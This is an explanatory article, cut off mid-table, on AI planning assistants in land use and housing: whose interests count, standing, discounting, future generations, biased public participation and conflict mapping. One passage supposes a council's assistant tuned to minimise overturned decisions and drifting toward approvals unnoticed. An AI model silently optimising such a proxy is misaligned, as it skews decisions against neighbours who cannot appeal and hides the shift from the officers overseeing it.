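# AI planning assistants and irreconcilable interests in land use and housing

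## How land use decisions are made and what AI assistants do in them

A planning assistant is an AI system that helps someone prepare, judge or contest a decision about land use or housing. A council officer might use one to get through a backlog of loft extension applications, a developer to look for land, and a resident to object to a block of flats. Many of the newer assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can read, summarise and write documents. Others are mapping or scoring programs. All of them work on decisions with several stakeholders, meaning people whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they use the tool or take part. Stakeholders often want things that cannot all happen on the same piece of land.

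### Plans and applications

English councils make land use decisions by drawing up a plan for their whole area and by deciding individual applications to build. There are more than 500,000 applications a year, according to *Data-driven development management* (2026), a post by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team.

A local plan identifies what development an area needs, where it should go and what land to protect over the next ten years. According to the House of Commons Library's *Planning in England*, mayors and other strategic authorities set a wider framework for at least 25 years, and parish councils or local groups may write a plan for their own neighbourhood. Council officers draft most of the local plan while landowners, developers and residents press their case. An independent inspector then examines whether the plan is lawful and "sound", which under the government's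 *Plain English guide to the planning system* (2015) includes being justified and consistent with national policy. Much of the financial gain from development depends on this stage, because a field can multiply in value if the plan marks it for housing, and the field beside it may be left out.

An application concerns one proposal on one site. The council publicises it, normally for 21 days, and anyone may send in a written comment, which planners call a representation. The council must then decide in line with its plan unless "material considerations", meaning matters it may lawfully take into account, indicate otherwise. There is no set list of these, but the courts have generally ruled that purely private interests, such as the value of the house next door, do not qualify. The council can therefore weigh a neighbour's objection that a new wall will darken her kitchen, but not her objection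 that it will take £20,000 off the value of her house. The law has already determined which interests count before any software is used. The council must take representations into account, but it may still approve a scheme that most of them oppose.

Council officers decide about 90% or more of planning applications, and committees of elected councillors decide the rest. Matthew Pennycook (2026), the minister for housing and planning, told Parliament in March that 96% of decisions never reach a committee, while the House of Commons Library puts the committees' share at around 10%. Since 31 October 2026, a national scheme has required councils to leave householder applications (such as extensions and loft conversions) and minor housing schemes to officers. A larger scheme can go to committee if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor refer it. The government has aimed its own AI tools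 at householder cases, where one official reads the output and no committee reviews the decision.

Councils must consult certain outside organisations, called statutory consultees, on some applications, such as the Environment Agency on flood risk. The government cut back these duties in August 2026, so councils no longer need a public body's sign-off where a case does not call for specialist advice. If the council refuses an application, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national agency, but objectors cannot appeal an approval. They can ask a court for judicial review within six weeks, but the court rules only on how the council reached its decision, not on its merits.

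In most of the United States, more of the argument happens before anyone applies for a permit. A city's zoning code assigns each lot to a district and sets the uses, heights and distances from the boundary allowed there. A proposal that meets the code generally gets its permit "by right", and disputes tend to be about rezonings and variances (permissions to depart from the code). England has recently moved somewhat closer to this approach. The August 2026 edition of the *National Planning Policy Framework*, the government's statement of planning policy, contains standard national policies for deciding applications. Cornerstone Barristers' *The revised NPPF* points out that a local policy materially inconsistent with them now gets "very limited weight". The government's press release, *Full steam ahead to fast-track more homes near stations*, lists among the changes less reliance on subjective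 judgement and a default "yes" to homes within reasonable walking distance of well-connected stations.

Software can apply firmer rules more easily, because checking a height limit is simpler than weighing the sides of a dispute. But whoever writes such a rule still chooses between interests, and does so in advance for every site the rule covers.

### Homes on a car park

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer wants to build a block of flats, some of them affordable, on a surface car park near a station. A terrace of houses backs on to the site. Policy favours the developer from the outset. According to *NPPF 2026* (2026), a summary by the property consultancy Rapleys, the new framework gives substantial weight to the benefits of reusing underused land, such as car parks.

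The families in the terrace lose some afternoon sun, some privacy in their gardens and the bays where their visitors park. They may gain a livelier high street, if they want one. For renters elsewhere in the town, more homes may ease rents a little, or the new block may draw in richer tenants and push nearby rents up. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. The developer gains if the flats sell for more than the combined cost of the land, the construction and the council's demands. The people who would live in the block probably gain most per head, but hardly any of them know it, since some live two boroughs away and some are still at school. Anyone may comment on the application, but the council cannot notify future residents because it does not know who they will be.

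Some of these conflicts are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Funding for affordable homes comes close. Councils secure many of these homes through section 106 agreements, in which a developer takes on obligations to get planning permission. These agreements accounted for 36% of the affordable homes delivered in England in 2024–25, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2026). Once the developer has paid for the land and knows the sale prices, every pound spent on lowering rents reduces its profit. This holds only within limits, because if the council asks for too much, the developer drops the project and the tenants lose as well.

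Privacy is easier to protect, because an architect can face the living rooms towards the street and put frosted bathroom windows at the back, which keeps the gardens private without making the flats much worse. Likewise, if half the parking bays are empty on most days, building on that half would barely affect drivers.

The top storey would give several households a home but take the winter sun from a few gardens. The households may gain far more than the neighbours lose, so the conflict is not zero-sum, but the gain and the loss fall on different people, and no design keeps both the storey and the sun. The developer could offer the neighbours money, and some might take it. If one of them would not give up the light for any sum, someone has to choose between the two sides. Their interests are irreconcilable, meaning that they still conflict after people have agreed on the facts, improved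 the design and considered compensation.

### Six jobs for a planning assistant

People use AI tools at different stages of a case like the car park, and the tools usually affect others besides their users.

| Job | Who uses the tool | Whom else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | Council policy and housing teams, developers | Owners and neighbours of the sites, people who need homes |
| Checking applications | Council officers | Applicants, neighbours, future occupants |
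| Summarising comments | Officers and councillors | Everyone who wrote in, and those who did not |
| Drawing up plans | Planners and their consultants | Everyone who lives or will live in the area |
| Sharing out homes | Housing officers | Households on the waiting list |
| Writing objections | Residents and campaign groups | Applicants, would-be occupants, the officers who must read the letters |

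Lewisham, a borough in south-east London, has tried using AI to find housing sites. The government case study *Lewisham identifies over 3,000 small sites with housing potential* describes a pilot from a 2024 funding round. The council worked with the architects RCKa, and the team trained a model on the typical shapes and sizes of small sites within freehold boundaries, such as gaps between houses, land behind them and plots on side streets. The tool identified 3,017 sites with room for an estimated 9,747 homes. Officers had previously relied on their own knowledge and manual review.

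The total is best read as a count of candidate sites. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 76% depending on the type of site, and officers still had to check each one against the council's design guide. The case study does not define accuracy, so it is unclear whether the errors were mostly unsuitable plots that the tool included or suitable plots that it missed. The difference matters because officers can remove an unsuitable plot from the list but have no reason to look at one that the tool left off the map. Even a suitable site may not become a home, since the council had approved only about four in ten of the applications that it analysed alongside the pilot.

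RCKa's *Small Sites AI* reports capacity for more than 850,000 homes across London's suburbs "with negligible impact on local character and amenities". Others could test the estimate of the number of homes, but calling the impact "negligible" is RCKa's opinion about streets where other people live.

Staff shortages explain much of the demand for tools that check planning applications. Eichler (2026), in *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union*, reported union research that found one in ten council planning posts in England vacant. Eichler (2026), in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*, described a government prototype that sorts and summarises householder applications and gives the officer an initial assessment. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils tested it, and the aim is to cut the average case from eight weeks to four. A companion tool, Extract,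 turns old paper plans and maps into usable data. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the government, cuts assessment time by up to 58%. The figures for these tools are all about speed, which is what short-staffed councils most want and what is easiest to measure. A London Assembly committee is still investigating, according to the Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026).

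Planning officers may have thousands of consultation comments to read, and tools such as PlanAI summarise them. Residents also use AI assistants, and by November 2025 Planning Portal had run a headline about AI tools assisting local objectors. One model may therefore summarise letters that another wrote.

Planners have long drawn up plans with the help of planning support systems, software that models or compares land use options. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Urban planning in the era of large language models*, propose a workflow centred on LLMs. A planner first discusses concepts with an LLM, and an image-generating model then turns the agreed description into layouts. Finally, LLMs prompted to answer as people with given profiles play the part of residents, so that the planner can see how people might use the place. The same team gave a 70-billion-parameter model questions from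 the professional planning exam and found that it outscored the top 10% of human planners. This is good evidence that the model has planning knowledge, but it has little bearing on decisions such as whose street should get a bus depot. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design*, reviewed the wider field and judged that such models could draft text, images and simple three-dimensional models but could not yet, on their own, produce a comprehensive plan that complies with regulations.

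Tools that allocate homes are mostly older and simpler. A council with more applicants than social homes ranks households by points or bands, using criteria such as overcrowding and medical need, and offers the next flat to the highest-ranked household. Each offer is strictly zero-sum because a flat given to one household is no longer available to the next in line.

### The user and the people affected

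A tool may do everything its user asks and still be badly aligned with the other people it affects, in that it pursues something other than what they need. Suppose a resident of the terrace asks an LLM for the strongest possible letter against the flats. A good assistant will leave out her worry about house prices, which the council must ignore, and develop the argument about loss of light, which the council must consider. This serves her well, but the family that would have rented the top-floor flat has no letter making their case.

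Few people would call that a defect, given that the developer pays consultants to argue the other way. The council's own assistant is more troubling, because the council is meant to act for everyone. The officer who uses it wants sound decisions quickly, but the appeal system gives that officer lopsided feedback. An applicant may well appeal against a bad refusal, while a bad approval usually goes unchallenged because the neighbours have no right to appeal. If a software company tuned its assistant to minimise overturned decisions, the assistant could drift towards approval without any officer noticing a fault. This is an inference from the appeal rules, not a finding about any existing product, but a buyer could reasonably ask the company what it tuned for.

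Ulrich Graute makes a similar point in the Academy of Social Sciences' *AI in urban planning*. Graute warns that a capable machine with the wrong objective will achieve it regardless of the unwanted consequences, so citizens need to see how people program objectives and preferences into the machine. This remedy assumes that somebody wrote the preferences down, but often they are only implied by a single adjective.

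### When 20 metres is "adequate"

Suppose the rear windows of the new flats would be 20 metres from those of the terrace. Anyone with the drawings can check that measurement. But if the assistant describes the distance as "adequate" in its report, it is making a value judgement, a choice about what matters or who matters more, which facts alone cannot settle.

English design guides differ on how far apart homes should be to protect privacy. Bradford's, quoted in Designing Buildings Wiki's *Privacy distance*, treats 20 to 23 metres as normal and accepts 15 in city centres. *EDG Rear Privacy*, from the Essex Design Guide, refers to 25 metres between the backs of houses, and also requires new houses that run parallel to existing ones to be at least 15 metres from the existing garden boundary. Wakefield Council's *B5.4.2 Separation distances* allows shorter distances where the council wants more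 homes per hectare, provided that privacy and daylight remain adequate. Essex's guide openly favours existing residents with its additional boundary rule. The differences between the guides reflect how each council balances the interests of residents and newcomers, rather than a dispute about how far a person can see through a window.

When an assistant reports "20 metres, against the 20 that this council's guide requires", it passes on the council's trade-off and identifies it as the council's. If it reports only "adequate", the standard may have come from that guide, another county's guide or no identifiable source, and an officer with forty cases has little reason to ask which. "Adequate" also leaves out the other side of the trade-off, which is how many flats the developer would lose by moving the block back.

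Anyone who builds, buys or judges a planning assistant therefore faces two questions. Whose preferences should the assistant optimise for, or only present to the people who decide? And how can it show who would lose what under each option without silently making the choice itself?

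## Deciding whose interests count

Before an assistant can compare options, someone has to decide whose gains and losses count. In cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's good and bad effects in money, economists say that a person or group has standing if their gains and losses are included. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to standing, and Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, finds that they still often ignore it. Wrongly leaving out a group is hard to spot afterwards, because the total is the same as if the project had no effect on that group.

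### Five possible lists

Some tools can reasonably consider only their user's interests. A resident who wants help with an objection knows what she wants, can correct the assistant when it misunderstands her, and faces opponents who have help of their own. A developer's appraisal software likewise considers only the developer's interests. The textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* distinguishes financial appraisals of this kind, which take a firm's point of view, from social ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to a planning officer, because the officer has no personal stake in the car park and works for an employer that is meant to act for other people.

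A council could count the voters of its area instead. They pay council tax, live with the results and can remove the councillors. Cost-benefit analysts usually do something similar at national level. According to Dobes, the orthodox approach is to count the whole of society, or at least the country's legal citizens, apparently because their taxes pay for projects. But with housing, the choice of boundary settles much of the dispute in advance. The household two boroughs away that would rent one of the flats has no vote in the town, possibly because it could never afford to live there. If a town has built little for thirty years, its electorate consists largely of people who were able to find a home there. And where a national grant helps to pay for the affordable flats, the household outside the town has contributed to the grant too, so the argument from taxes does not justify counting only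 the town's voters.

Under the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests a decision affects should count in it. The principle is appealing because living outside a boundary does not make a person's loss any smaller. But the political theorist Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that it is circular, because nobody can say who is affected until they know which options are being considered and which one will be chosen. If the council is choosing between four storeys and five, the people affected are a few gardeners and the households that would live on the top floor. If someone adds a health centre to the options, several thousand patients are affected too. Goodin concluded that a consistent version of the principle would have to include almost everyone, everywhere.

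A planning tool can use a cruder method to decide whose interests count. Its builder can fix the options, trace their effects and apply a published cut-off, such as a minimum loss of winter sun. The cut-off is a value judgement, so the council should set it rather than the software supplier.

Legal rights offer a firmer boundary. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, argued that standing and rights are the same issue. Legislators and courts have already decided in public who holds which rights, so a tool builder does not have to invent a list of whose interests count. However, rights over land mostly belong to people who already own or occupy some, and nobody has a right to live in a flat that does not exist yet. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle the hard cases using the value assumptions that cost-benefit analysis already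 makes. That helps people who accept those assumptions, but it gives a resident who rejects them no reason to accept the resulting list.

Some people would count only the worst off, or count them first. A family in one room of a hostel has more at stake in a flat than most neighbours have in an hour of sunshine. Counting only the worst off is too narrow, since it would exclude a pensioner who loses the only sun in her garden, because she owns her house. The idea works better as a claim about priority among people who already count, which makes it a matter of weights, the numbers that set how much each group counts relative to the others. The Equality Act 2010 is milder, requiring councils to have due regard to equality of opportunity for groups such as disabled and older people, but not to decide in their favour.

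The all-affected list with a published cut-off is probably the best starting point for a council's assistant. Officers can openly remove a group from the list and give a reason, but few will notice a group that was never on it. However, the council may not lawfully act on everything the list contains.

### What the law lets a council weigh

English planning law limits which effects can be considered more than whose views can be, so a single letter can contain some points that count and others that do not. The courts have kept the test for a material consideration broad. The consideration must serve a planning purpose, meaning that it relates to the use of land, and it must be relevant to the application in question. The usual results for the car park are as follows.

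| Point in a letter | Can the council weigh it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The block will darken my kitchen | Yes | It concerns living conditions next to the site |
| The block will infringe my legal right to light | No | This is a private property right, which a civil court can enforce |
| My house will lose £20,000 | Normally no | It is a purely private financial interest |
| I will lose my view of the hills | Normally no | Nobody has a right to a view over someone else's land |
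| The side streets will fill with parked cars | Yes | It concerns the effect of the development on the area |
| The developer is greedy | No | Permission goes with the land, whoever owns it |
| The town needs more homes | Yes | Meeting housing need is a planning purpose |

The law excludes property values because planning regulates land in the public interest and does not insure private assets, though this can seem harsh to the person losing the £20,000. There is also an economic reason to exclude them. If buyers would pay less for the house because its kitchen is dark, counting both the fall in price and the loss of light would count the same harm twice. If prices fall because the town has more homes, the next buyer saves the money that the seller loses.

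Economists, though, often use house prices to estimate how much people mind noise or shade, so a price can be evidence of a harm that does count. An assistant that discards every sentence containing the words "property value" may also discard the complaint about the kitchen. It should sort each point by the underlying harm.

A similar rule applies to offers of money. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered a wind turbine in Gloucestershire whose developer had promised 4% of its turnover to a community fund. The court held that the council should not have counted the promise in the scheme's favour, because the payments did not relate to the use of the land. The car park's developer may pay the neighbours to drop their objections, but the council cannot treat the payment as a reason for approval.

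An assistant should report how many households an effect would reach separately from how many people wrote in about it. The number of households matters because shading forty gardens is worse than shading one. The number of objections does not settle a case, because four hundred copies of one letter raise the same points as one copy, and a single letter with a photograph of the site under water could matter more. The number of objections also depends on whom the council notified and who had time to write.

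The last row of the table covers future occupants. The law counts them as an amount of housing need, without identifying particular households.

### People who would move in

Whittington and MacRae describe several ways of giving someone standing, and these help to show what that quantity leaves out.

People can have standing by taking part. A would-be tenant may comment on the application like anyone else, but she would first have to find out that she might one day live in a block planned for another town. Analysts can instead count her preferences, if she has meaningful ones, by looking at the council's housing register, the rents that similar households pay or a survey of people who recently moved into flats nearby. For someone who cannot express a preference, such as a toddler who would get a bedroom, analysts can count effects on welfare. A representative whom the person did not choose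 can also speak for them. A housing officer could do this, and in practice the developer often does, although the developer's interests and the tenant's conflict over the rent.

All four routes can work for people alive now, and an analyst can estimate how much they would gain. That gain is the difference in value to them between the new flat and the best home they would otherwise have. A couple paying the full market rent may be only slightly better off than in their second choice, while a family leaving a hostel for a social flat gains a great deal. An assistant that credits each household with the whole value of a home overstates the case for building. But it may understate the case if it counts only the households that move into the new block, because most of them leave a home behind for somebody else.

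People not yet born cannot take part, and they have no preferences to survey. They also raise what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Where a town puts its homes affects who meets whom, and so which children are born, and it is odd to say that a decision harmed someone who would not have existed without it. A council can avoid most of this difficulty by considering the interests of whoever occupies the flat in 2080, since a damp flat is worse than a dry one for any occupant. This works for questions about building quality. It helps less with whether a larger future population is good in itself, but that question hardly affects a decision about a single car park, because nearly everyone who might live there would otherwise live somewhere else.

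### What a later benefit is worth now

An assessment can include future people and still shrink their interests almost to nothing. Cost-benefit analysts convert a later benefit into a present value with the formula

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where B is the benefit, r the discount rate per year and t the number of years. Take 100 units of benefit that arrive in 50 years. At 3.5% the divisor is about 5.6, so the benefit is worth about 18 units now. At 3% it is worth about 23.

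The UK Treasury has just moved from the higher of these rates to the lower. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new 3% headline rate in the Budget, and the government will review it every five years (University of York, 2026). The Treasury also uses lower rates for the distant future, because the forecasts behind the rates are uncertain. Its February guidance, *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026), set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, which made the 100 units worth about 20. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the study behind the change, recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods, which would make them worth about 25. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so a tool builder should take the rates for later years from the current Treasury guidance, not from the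 review.

The February guidance breaks the old 3.5% into parts. Two percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them. One point covers the risk of catastrophes and other shocks. The remaining half point is "pure time preference", society's impatience to have benefits sooner. For projects lasting over 50 years, the guidance called for a second calculation without this half point. The 100 units are then worth about 25 instead of 20, so about five units are lost only because the people who would enjoy them live later.

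CETEx, a research centre that responded to the Treasury's review, wanted this component set to zero, arguing that any higher figure favours present generations over future ones in a way that is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom kept it at half a percentage point, based on the best evidence and expert opinion they could find. They reached a lower overall rate mainly by expecting slower economic growth and allowing for rare disasters. The cut gives distant benefits more weight, but not because of a new view of what people today owe later generations.

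The size of the benefit, B, can matter more than the discount rate. Freeman and Groom recommend that analysts account for changes in scarcity by adjusting the benefit before they discount it. Suppose that homes become scarcer and the value of living in one rises by 2% a year faster than prices in general. A home that provides 100 units of benefit today would then provide about 269 units in 50 years. At a 3% discount rate, that is worth about 61 units now, compared with about 23 without the adjustment. The 2% is an assumption, and so is the 0% implied by making no adjustment.

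The formula has a narrower role in planning than this discussion may suggest. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated October 2026), the appraisal guidance these rates come from, covers proposals that use public money, and many English councils require their staff to follow it for such proposals. If the council owns the car park and is deciding whether to sell it or build on it, its analysts may well discount, but an officer deciding a private application does not.

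Discounting also treats everyone who benefits in a given year alike. The benefit to a child who is six now and rents a flat at 30 is discounted as much as the benefit that same year to a neighbour who is not born yet. For projects that span generations, Freeman and Groom advise showing the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A planning assistant could do this with a simple chart, which would probably tell councillors more than a single present value.

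### Speaking for people who are absent

Researchers in Japan have tried assigning people to represent future generations, an approach known as Future Design that began partly in the laboratory. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and a sustainable option that left more for the groups after them. When one member was assigned to represent those later groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% otherwise.

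The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the idea on a real policy while preparing its long-term vision for 2060. Hara and colleagues describe the exercise in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (2019). Residents worked in four small groups. Two groups discussed the town as themselves, and the other two imagined living there in 2060 at their present ages. Each present-day group then had to agree with one of the future groups on a list of measures.

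The present-day groups mostly began with current problems, such as services for children and older people. The future groups were more willing to propose slow and difficult projects that built on the town's strengths, and many of their ideas remained after the negotiation. Yahaba's officials kept using the method in later planning.

These results show that giving people a role can change what they argue for. They are weaker evidence that the arguments match what anyone in 2060 will want. The groups were small and all from one town, the participants did not have to pay for what they proposed, and people tend to favor the future when a researcher tells them to speak for it. For housing, a further problem is that everyone playing a future resident already lived in Yahaba. They represented the town's later generations as they imagined them, but families who would have moved in from elsewhere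 were still unrepresented.

Wales has a permanent guardian for future generations, a commissioner created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, and the commissioner's job is to hold them to it. The commissioner can review what a body does and make recommendations, and the body must publish a response, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although the inquiry inspector had supported it. Howe's opposition may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because Drakeford gave the road's cost and environmental damage as his reasons.

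A guardian for future generations also depends on the goodwill of people alive today. Israel's parliament set up a commission for this purpose in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term.

Critics of all these arrangements object that nobody can verify what absent people want. Voters can remove a councillor who misreads them, but the people of 2080 cannot correct a guardian, who may pass off personal politics as their wishes. The same objection applies to an LLM that plays the part of a resident.

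Some claims about future occupants are more reliable than others. A council can safely assume that the occupants of 2080 will want a building that does not flood. Nobody knows whether they will want a parking space, and a guardian who claims to know deserves little trust. When a preference is this hard to predict, the council can favour a design that later people can change, such as a parking deck with level floors and ceilings high enough to convert into flats. Claims about people who would move in soon are easier to check, because the council can survey the first occupants a year after the block opens and compare their answers with what the assistant assumed about them.

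### The developer's profit

Developers are also stakeholders, and there is a reasonable case for counting their profit. It goes to shareholders, some of whom are saving for retirement, and a standard cost-benefit analysis counts a pound of gain whoever receives it. The case against is that planning permission is a public decision, and a council has no more reason to protect a developer's profit than a neighbour's house price.

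English practice mostly treats profit as a means of getting homes built. Nobody builds without a sufficient return, so councils consider whether a scheme is viable, meaning that it can meet the council's demands and still be worth building. For years, national guidance has suggested 15–20% of the value of the finished scheme as a suitable return for developers when councils draw up plans. If the car park flats would sell for £12 million, that is between £1.8 million and £2.4 million. If the developer expects £3 million, that is £600,000 more than the scheme seems to need, even at the top of the range. The actual conflict between the developer and the future tenants is over this £600,000.

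Developers reply that successful schemes have to pay for failed ones, and that a council that takes every surplus will receive fewer applications. This is a reasonable argument for a higher threshold, but profit is still a means of getting homes built. A bigger problem is that the estimate of what the scheme needs usually comes from the developer's own consultants, who have an incentive to make it high.

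An assistant can easily count profit twice, once as a gain to the developer and again through the homes that the profit makes possible. It is cleaner to treat the necessary return as a condition that every realistic option must meet, and to list any surplus separately, naming who would receive it. People can then see the choice of whether to count that surplus in the scheme's favour. A council's tool should not count it by default, in line with how the law treats the neighbour's £20,000.

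### A register of who counts

Whittington and MacRae thought that problems of standing "are not always resolvable, but should be treated more explicitly". For a planning assistant, the obvious way to do that is with a stakeholder register, which the council would publish with each assessment. The register for the car park might look like this.

| Group and interest | Counted? | On whose authority | Evidence, and who speaks for them |
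|---|---|---|---|
| Terrace households: light, privacy, parking | Yes | Planning law and the local plan | Drawings, a parking survey, their own letters |
| Terrace households: house prices | No | The courts | None needed |
| Households that would move in soon | Yes, as housing need | National policy and the local plan | Housing register; nobody speaks for them directly |
| Renters elsewhere in the town: rents | Reported as a range, with no score | The council's head of planning | Published studies; the direction is uncertain |
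| Occupants in 2080 | Yes, for safety and adaptability only | A vote of the planning committee | Flood and design data; nobody can check their wishes |
| Developer: return needed to build | As a condition | National viability guidance | The developer's figures, with an independent check |
| Developer: any surplus | Shown but not counted | A vote of the planning committee | The same figures |

The authority column matters most. A supplier has to build some list of interests into its product, even if only by choosing which data to load. If the accurate entry is "supplier's default", no public body has made the choice, and the council should adopt or change that default before an officer relies on the output. The council should take the same care over the "no" entries and publish them, because people left out of the assessment can challenge the omission only if it has been published.

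A register has drawbacks. It gives objectors something to challenge in court, and some residents will be angry to read that a loss they care about does not count. It can also mislead, because a group may be listed as "counted" while its weight in the calculation is close to zero. The council would need to publish the weights beside the register to show how much each group counts.

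## Collecting the views of the people affected

A council that has listed the groups whose interests count still has to find out what those groups want. Most of the input to a planning assistant comes from people who speak at meetings, fill in map surveys or write letters. Some groups do this far more than others, and an assistant that summarises the comments accurately will reproduce the imbalance.

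### Who speaks at meetings

Some of the best evidence on public meetings comes from Massachusetts, where the law requires planning and zoning boards to keep detailed minutes. In most towns around Boston, the minutes include the name and address of every member of the public who speaks. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used the minutes of 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017 to collect comments on proposals for more than one home. They identified 3,123 speakers and matched 83% of them to the state's voter file, which shows people's age, sex and when they registered at their current address.

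Speakers opposed the housing in 63% of comments and supported it in under 15%. They were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters, and had been registered at the same address for an average of 17 years, compared with 12. The voter file does not show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 people who had spoken in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 22% of those speakers but 39% of the town.

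Einstein and colleagues favour the explanation that a new building burdens a few people nearby, while its benefits are spread thinly over many, some of whom live in another town. This fits their finding that older people were more likely to speak, but among those who spoke, age did not predict who opposed the housing. A council that persuaded more young neighbours to attend might therefore still hear mostly objections.

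The researchers also compared the comments with a 2010 referendum on a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning in towns that have little of it. In the towns they studied, 56% of voters wanted to keep the law. Support was highest in Cambridge, at 80%, yet only 40% of the comments at its meetings favoured the homes under discussion. Meetings probably overstate opposition, but part of the gap may come from people who support the law in general and oppose particular buildings.

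Holding meetings online does not seem to make the speakers much more representative. In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise for meetings that the pandemic had moved online, and matched 798 speakers to voter records. Only 13% of the speakers supported the proposed housing, and 61% opposed it. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters in general. The pandemic may itself have kept renters and parents of young children away, so the results may not apply to online meetings in normal times.

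A larger study had a better comparison, because Californian cities stopped taking live remote comments at different times. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed council meetings in 115 of these cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were, except perhaps in age. Agendas with land use items drew noticeably more members of the public. Homeowners made up 74% of speakers and 70% of other registered voters, although the ownership data over-represent smaller cities. That gap is much smaller than the one in Massachusetts, so anyone building a planning assistant cannot take a correction factor from one place and apply it in another.

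English residents mostly write to the council, which takes less effort than speaking at an evening meeting, so the American figures do not show how large the imbalance is in English representations. The incentives are still much the same, because the council writes to residents of the terrace behind the car park but nobody contacts the households that would rent the flats.

Meetings are still useful for learning about a site. Almost a quarter of the opposing comments in Massachusetts concerned traffic and nearly 15% concerned flooding. Many described water in a particular basement or street. An assistant can pass on such a comment as evidence about the land without treating the number of speakers as a measure of public opinion.

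### How the question changes the answer

Even a representative sample can give contradictory answers, depending on whether the council asks about the town or the street. *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (Hankinson 2018) used two surveys to compare people's support for new housing at each scale. One was an exit poll of 1,660 San Francisco voters in November 2015. According to Hankinson's 2017 working paper, 84% of the renters and 73% of the homeowners said they would vote for 10% more housing in the city.

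The ballot that day included a proposal to halt most new housing in one district, the Mission, for at least 18 months, exempting very small schemes and those reserved for people on low and middle incomes. Pollsters asked voters about a similar ban in their own neighbourhood, and 62% of renters supported it, compared with 40% of homeowners. Among renters who wanted more housing citywide, 52% supported the neighbourhood ban.

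The other survey, with 3,019 respondents across the United States, suggests a reason. People chose between pairs of imaginary buildings whose height, distance, share of affordable flats and other features varied at random. Homeowners' support for a building with no affordable flats was about 8 percentage points lower when it was an eighth of a mile away than when it was two miles away. Renters in general did not mind how close it was. But in the most expensive fifth of cities, renters' support for such a building was 12 points lower at the shorter distance, while their support for buildings with affordable flats was no lower. The drop was concentrated among renters who wanted prices in their city to come down. Hankinson concluded that these renters fear a new block will attract richer tenants and raise rents nearby, even if it lowers them slightly across the city.

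A renter near the car park could therefore object to the flats and also want the town to build thousands of homes, without being confused or insincere. An assistant that reads only the letters about the site, or only a town-wide poll, will miss half of her opinion. Choosing whether to ask about the site or the town is a value judgement about which half should guide the decision. A council can avoid making that judgement silently by asking both questions and reporting both answers.

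### Marking preferences on a map

Participatory GIS (geographic information system) surveys collect views about many places at once by asking people to mark places, values and preferences on a digital map. In *Identifying Environmental and Natural Resource Management Conflict Potential Using Participatory Mapping*, Brown, Kangas and colleagues (2017) describe one they ran in Finnish Lapland, where people disagree about mines and ski resorts. A town could use the same method for housing.

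To recruit participants, the researchers issued a press release, posted on social media, emailed local organisations, handed out leaflets, and sent invitation cards to 3,000 randomly chosen households. In total, 563 people took part.

Each participant then dragged markers onto an online map. Some markers represented ten kinds of value, such as hunting and fishing. Others showed where participants wanted more or less of a land use, such as mining or tourism development. Participants could place as many markers as they liked, and they placed 11,679 in all.

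Before mapping the results, analysts normally remove test entries, accidental duplicates and markers outside the study area. They also have to decide how to treat participants who place far more markers than others. In Lapland, the mean was about 21 markers per participant but the median was 12, so a minority placed a great many. Brown and colleagues therefore also counted how many different people had marked each disputed site. Analysts make a value judgement when they choose between keeping every marker, which gives more influence to people with more time or stronger feelings, and counting each person once per place, which gives everyone the same influence.

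Finally, the analysts divide the map into a grid and shade each cell by the number of markers in it, which produces a density map. The Lapland team used cells two kilometres wide because too many cells were empty when they were narrower. A town would need much smaller cells. If one cell covered both a car park and the meadow next to it, a marker supporting homes on the car park and one opposing homes on the meadow would look like a dispute, even though the people who placed them might agree completely.

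### A conflict index

A density map shows where people placed markers but not whether they agreed. Brown and Raymond proposed an index in 2014 that combines disagreement about a land use with the intensity of value that people attach to the place. As Brown and colleagues set it out, the index for one cell is

C = [max(min(S, O), 0.1) / max(S, O)] × V

where S is the number of markers supporting the land use, O the number opposing it and V the number of value markers of all kinds. The fraction divides the smaller camp by the larger, so it equals 1 when opinion is evenly split and approaches 0 when nearly everyone agrees. The 0.1 keeps the result above zero when one camp is empty. The researchers also tested a version that multiplies the fraction by the number of preference markers, S + O, instead of V.

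Suppose a town asks about new homes and gets these invented results for two cells.

| | Car park | Riverside meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Markers for homes (S) | 8 | 3 |
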